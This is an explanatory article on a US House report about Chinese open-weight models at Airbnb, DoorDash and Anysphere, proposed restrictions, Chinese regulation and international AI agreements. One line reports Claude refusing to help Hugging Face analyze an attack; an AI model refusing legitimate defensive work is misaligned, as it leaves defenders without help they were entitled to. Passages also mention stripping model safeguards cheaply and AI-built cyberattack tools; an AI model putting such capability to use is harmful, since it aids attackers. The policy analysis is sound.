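Two Republican committee chairmen in the US House of Representatives, John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, published a report on Chinese open-weight models on November 20, 2026. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China had spent seven months investigating why American companies use them. They focused on three companies:

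- **Airbnb** runs customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen. One helps to handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarizes about 250,000 support cases and calls a day.
- **DoorDash** has deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run. It estimates that replacing one of them, which is part of a larger system, could take six months.
- **Anysphere**, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi. It disclosed this only after the release, according to Jones (2026), in *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*.

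IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb and DoorDash told the committees they had no commercial agreement with any Chinese developer and had paid none. A ban on payments to Chinese developers would therefore not have affected either company. The committees acknowledge that running Chinese developers' models on American servers greatly reduces the risk of sending customers' data to China.

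The chairmen compare these models to equipment from Huawei and ZTE, two Chinese companies that sold cheap gear to small American phone carriers. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion program to replace it. Models are harder to trace than radios on a cell tower, because a company can rename a model, adapt it and build it into another product. In March, for example, Rakuten released Japan's largest model, and its configuration files showed that it was built on DeepSeek V3, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*.

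The chairmen are also worried about what the models can do. In September, an American developer reported that the newest open-weight model from Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had kept from the public five months earlier. Anyone with a few thousand dollars of computing can strip out such a model's safeguards. Zhipu was already on a US list of companies that need special permission to receive American technology, but that restriction didn't prevent it from building the model.

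### Whom could American restrictions reach?

Since the US government has little power over the Chinese developers, most of the report's 12 recommendations are aimed at Americans. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, and Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* describe the main ones:

- ban Chinese models from federal systems and federal contract work
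- remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure
- stop recipients of federal cybersecurity grants from spending the money on them
- require an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product
- test Chinese models systematically
- fund competitive American open-weight models

The government can enforce the first three because it pays or regulates the users. A ban that applied to everyone would be much harder to enforce. The Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea* asks whether such a ban would cover a Chinese model that an American startup had improved, or a modified version that a European company hosted. The same question applies to Rakuten's model.

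A general ban would also hurt American companies. In July, the startup investor Y Combinator and 178 founders and companies signed a letter against restrictions, citing a survey in which nearly half of responding founders used open-weight models in their products. Foreign competitors could keep using the Chinese models, while American startups would have to pay more or accept a weaker model. Nvidia, Microsoft and Dell argued in another letter that open weights strengthen competition and can improve security.

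These objections are strong against a general ban but weaker against keeping Chinese models out of power-grid controls, where the savings are small compared with the possible harm. The bill of materials seems useful either way, because a company can't replace or test a model it doesn't know it has.

None of these restrictions would stop attackers. The chairmen's report describes breaches at several large South Korean banks in September and October, in which the attacker reportedly used a hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. A rule for American delivery apps wouldn't have stopped that attacker, but better defenses might have. Defenders sometimes need open models too, as Hugging Face did when Claude refused to help it analyze an attack.

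### How China regulates its own developers

China's government can control what its developers release, but so far it has mostly let them publish their weights. Its main generative AI regulation, from 2023, covers services offered to the public inside China. Companies whose services could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. The regulation exempts developers that don't offer a service to the public in China, so it was not designed to protect foreigners who download a model.

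The regulation also requires the state to give equal weight to development and security. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, finds the same balance in President Xi Jinping's July speech. Many observers noticed that Xi encouraged open source, but he also called for AI to remain secure and controllable. Webster concludes that the government hasn't yet decided how to balance the two.

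China may be moving toward tighter control of its AI models. According to a Reuters report that Transpacifica discusses, China's Ministry of Commerce met with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI about limiting foreign access to their most advanced models, though the limits might apply only to future models. China's standards body has begun drafting rules on how developers release open models and how others reuse them. By October the government had proposed new export controls. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, interprets the proposal as a signal that China could cut off the supply, not a decision to do so.

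If China stopped open releases, it would achieve much of what the House chairmen want. It would also confirm their warning about dependence, though users would lose less than they would with a closed model. Airbnb, for example, could keep running its current version of Qwen but would not get better ones.

### Who would have to join an international agreement?

International proposals differ in how many governments and companies they need:

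| Proposal | Who has to take part for it to work | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Paris Call | Leading developers and their governments | The United States, China, Google and Meta haven't signed |
| Manchester Compact | The G20 countries, above all the United States and China | So far only a British proposal |
| International inspection agency | Every country with frontier training | Countries must admit inspectors |
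| Chip agreement | Countries that make advanced chips and chipmaking machines | China could build its own supply |
| Sharing safety research | One developer or government | Rivals may ignore it |

Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on November 9. The Next Web reported that the signers promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The alerts could be useful even among a few signers, but limits would be much less useful unless Google, Meta and the Chinese developers also joined.

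British Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a Manchester Compact on November 30, and Britain will pursue it when it leads the G20 in 2027. According to the Prime Minister's Office, the compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. The United States and China are both in the G20, so they would at least be present for the discussions. China also has its own forum, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which 29 countries founded in Shanghai in July.

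The most demanding plan is modelled on the rules for nuclear energy. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield proposes an agency that would check each country's oversight of frontier training, as the International Atomic Energy Agency checks nuclear plants. Under a separate treaty, only countries that pass these checks could import the newest AI chips. Each chip would have a unique identity in a registry, and inspectors could send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that didn't respond in time might be in use for a secret training run.

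The plan can start with the few countries that control the supply of AI chips. Belfield notes that many steps in making these chips depend on one to three companies, while each item on the main list of nuclear-related goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Access to chips would then give other countries a reason to join.

But models, unlike uranium, can be copied, and the treaty wouldn't reach weights people had already downloaded. Belfield acknowledges that the plan would be less useful if better methods reduced the computing needed for training or let developers spread it over many sites. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will probably make superintelligence possible on widely available hardware in the long run. The treaty could therefore give governments more time, but probably not permanent control.

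Rendall and colleagues put more hope in sharing safety research, which needs no treaty. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons, because a stolen Soviet warhead would have endangered Americans too. A method for keeping AI under control could be worth giving away for the same reason. Developers would have to remove anything from the shared research that also made models more capable.

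### Do domestic limits hand the lead to China?

The Trump administration and other opponents of regulation argue that American limits would let China get ahead. How soon that might happen depends on the size of the US lead and on how much a limit slows American developers. In written testimony to the House Select Committee on China, Yusuf Mahmood put the lead at about seven months. By Raschka's measure, the best Chinese open-weight model was only about three months behind in early December. Z.AI took about five months to match Mythos Preview at building cyberattack tools.

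If Chinese developers keep their current pace, the US lead would last this long:

| US lead today | Complete pause | Half speed | 5% slower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 months | 6 months | 5 years |
| 5 months | 5 months | 10 months | About 8 years |
| 7 months | 7 months | 14 months | About 12 years |

Audits and incident reports belong in the last column, if they slow developers at all. Anthropic's six-week delay would use up half of a three-month lead, or about a fifth of a seven-month one. The argument about China is therefore much stronger against a long pause than against most of the rules Congress is considering. It is also weaker against rules on sales than against rules on development, because conditions on selling a model in the United States would also bind Chinese sellers.

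A country can delay its developers and stay ahead if its lead exceeds the delay by a few months, a margin it needs because nobody can measure the lead precisely. The United States would need a lead of more than a year to adopt the 12-month delay from Gan's model and stay ahead, but none of these estimates is that high.

The table may overstate how much of its lead the US would lose by pausing, because Chinese developers also learn from American models. The House chairmen say that much of China's apparent progress comes from capabilities its developers extracted from those models. If that accounted for half of China's pace, a seven-month US pause would shorten the lead by only about three and a half months. People who believe that China mostly copies therefore have less reason to worry about an American slowdown. China's progress wouldn't slow immediately, though, since its developers could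 keep learning from models already on sale.

Rendall and colleagues also doubt that China is racing toward superintelligence. They see neither the secrecy of the nuclear arms race nor public statements that China intends to win, and they warn that American talk of a race could provoke one. That is some reason to expect China to negotiate. But it doesn't much reduce what a country would lose by pausing alone, because Moonshot and Z.AI have commercial reasons to catch up whatever their government intends.

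Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States could "cash in" part of a large lead to make AI safe at the critical moment. Rendall and colleagues reply that the current administration has shown little interest in whether superintelligence would be safe, so it might never use its lead that way. China might also attack before the United States could do so. A lead is a reason to accept more danger now only if the country will use it to slow down later.
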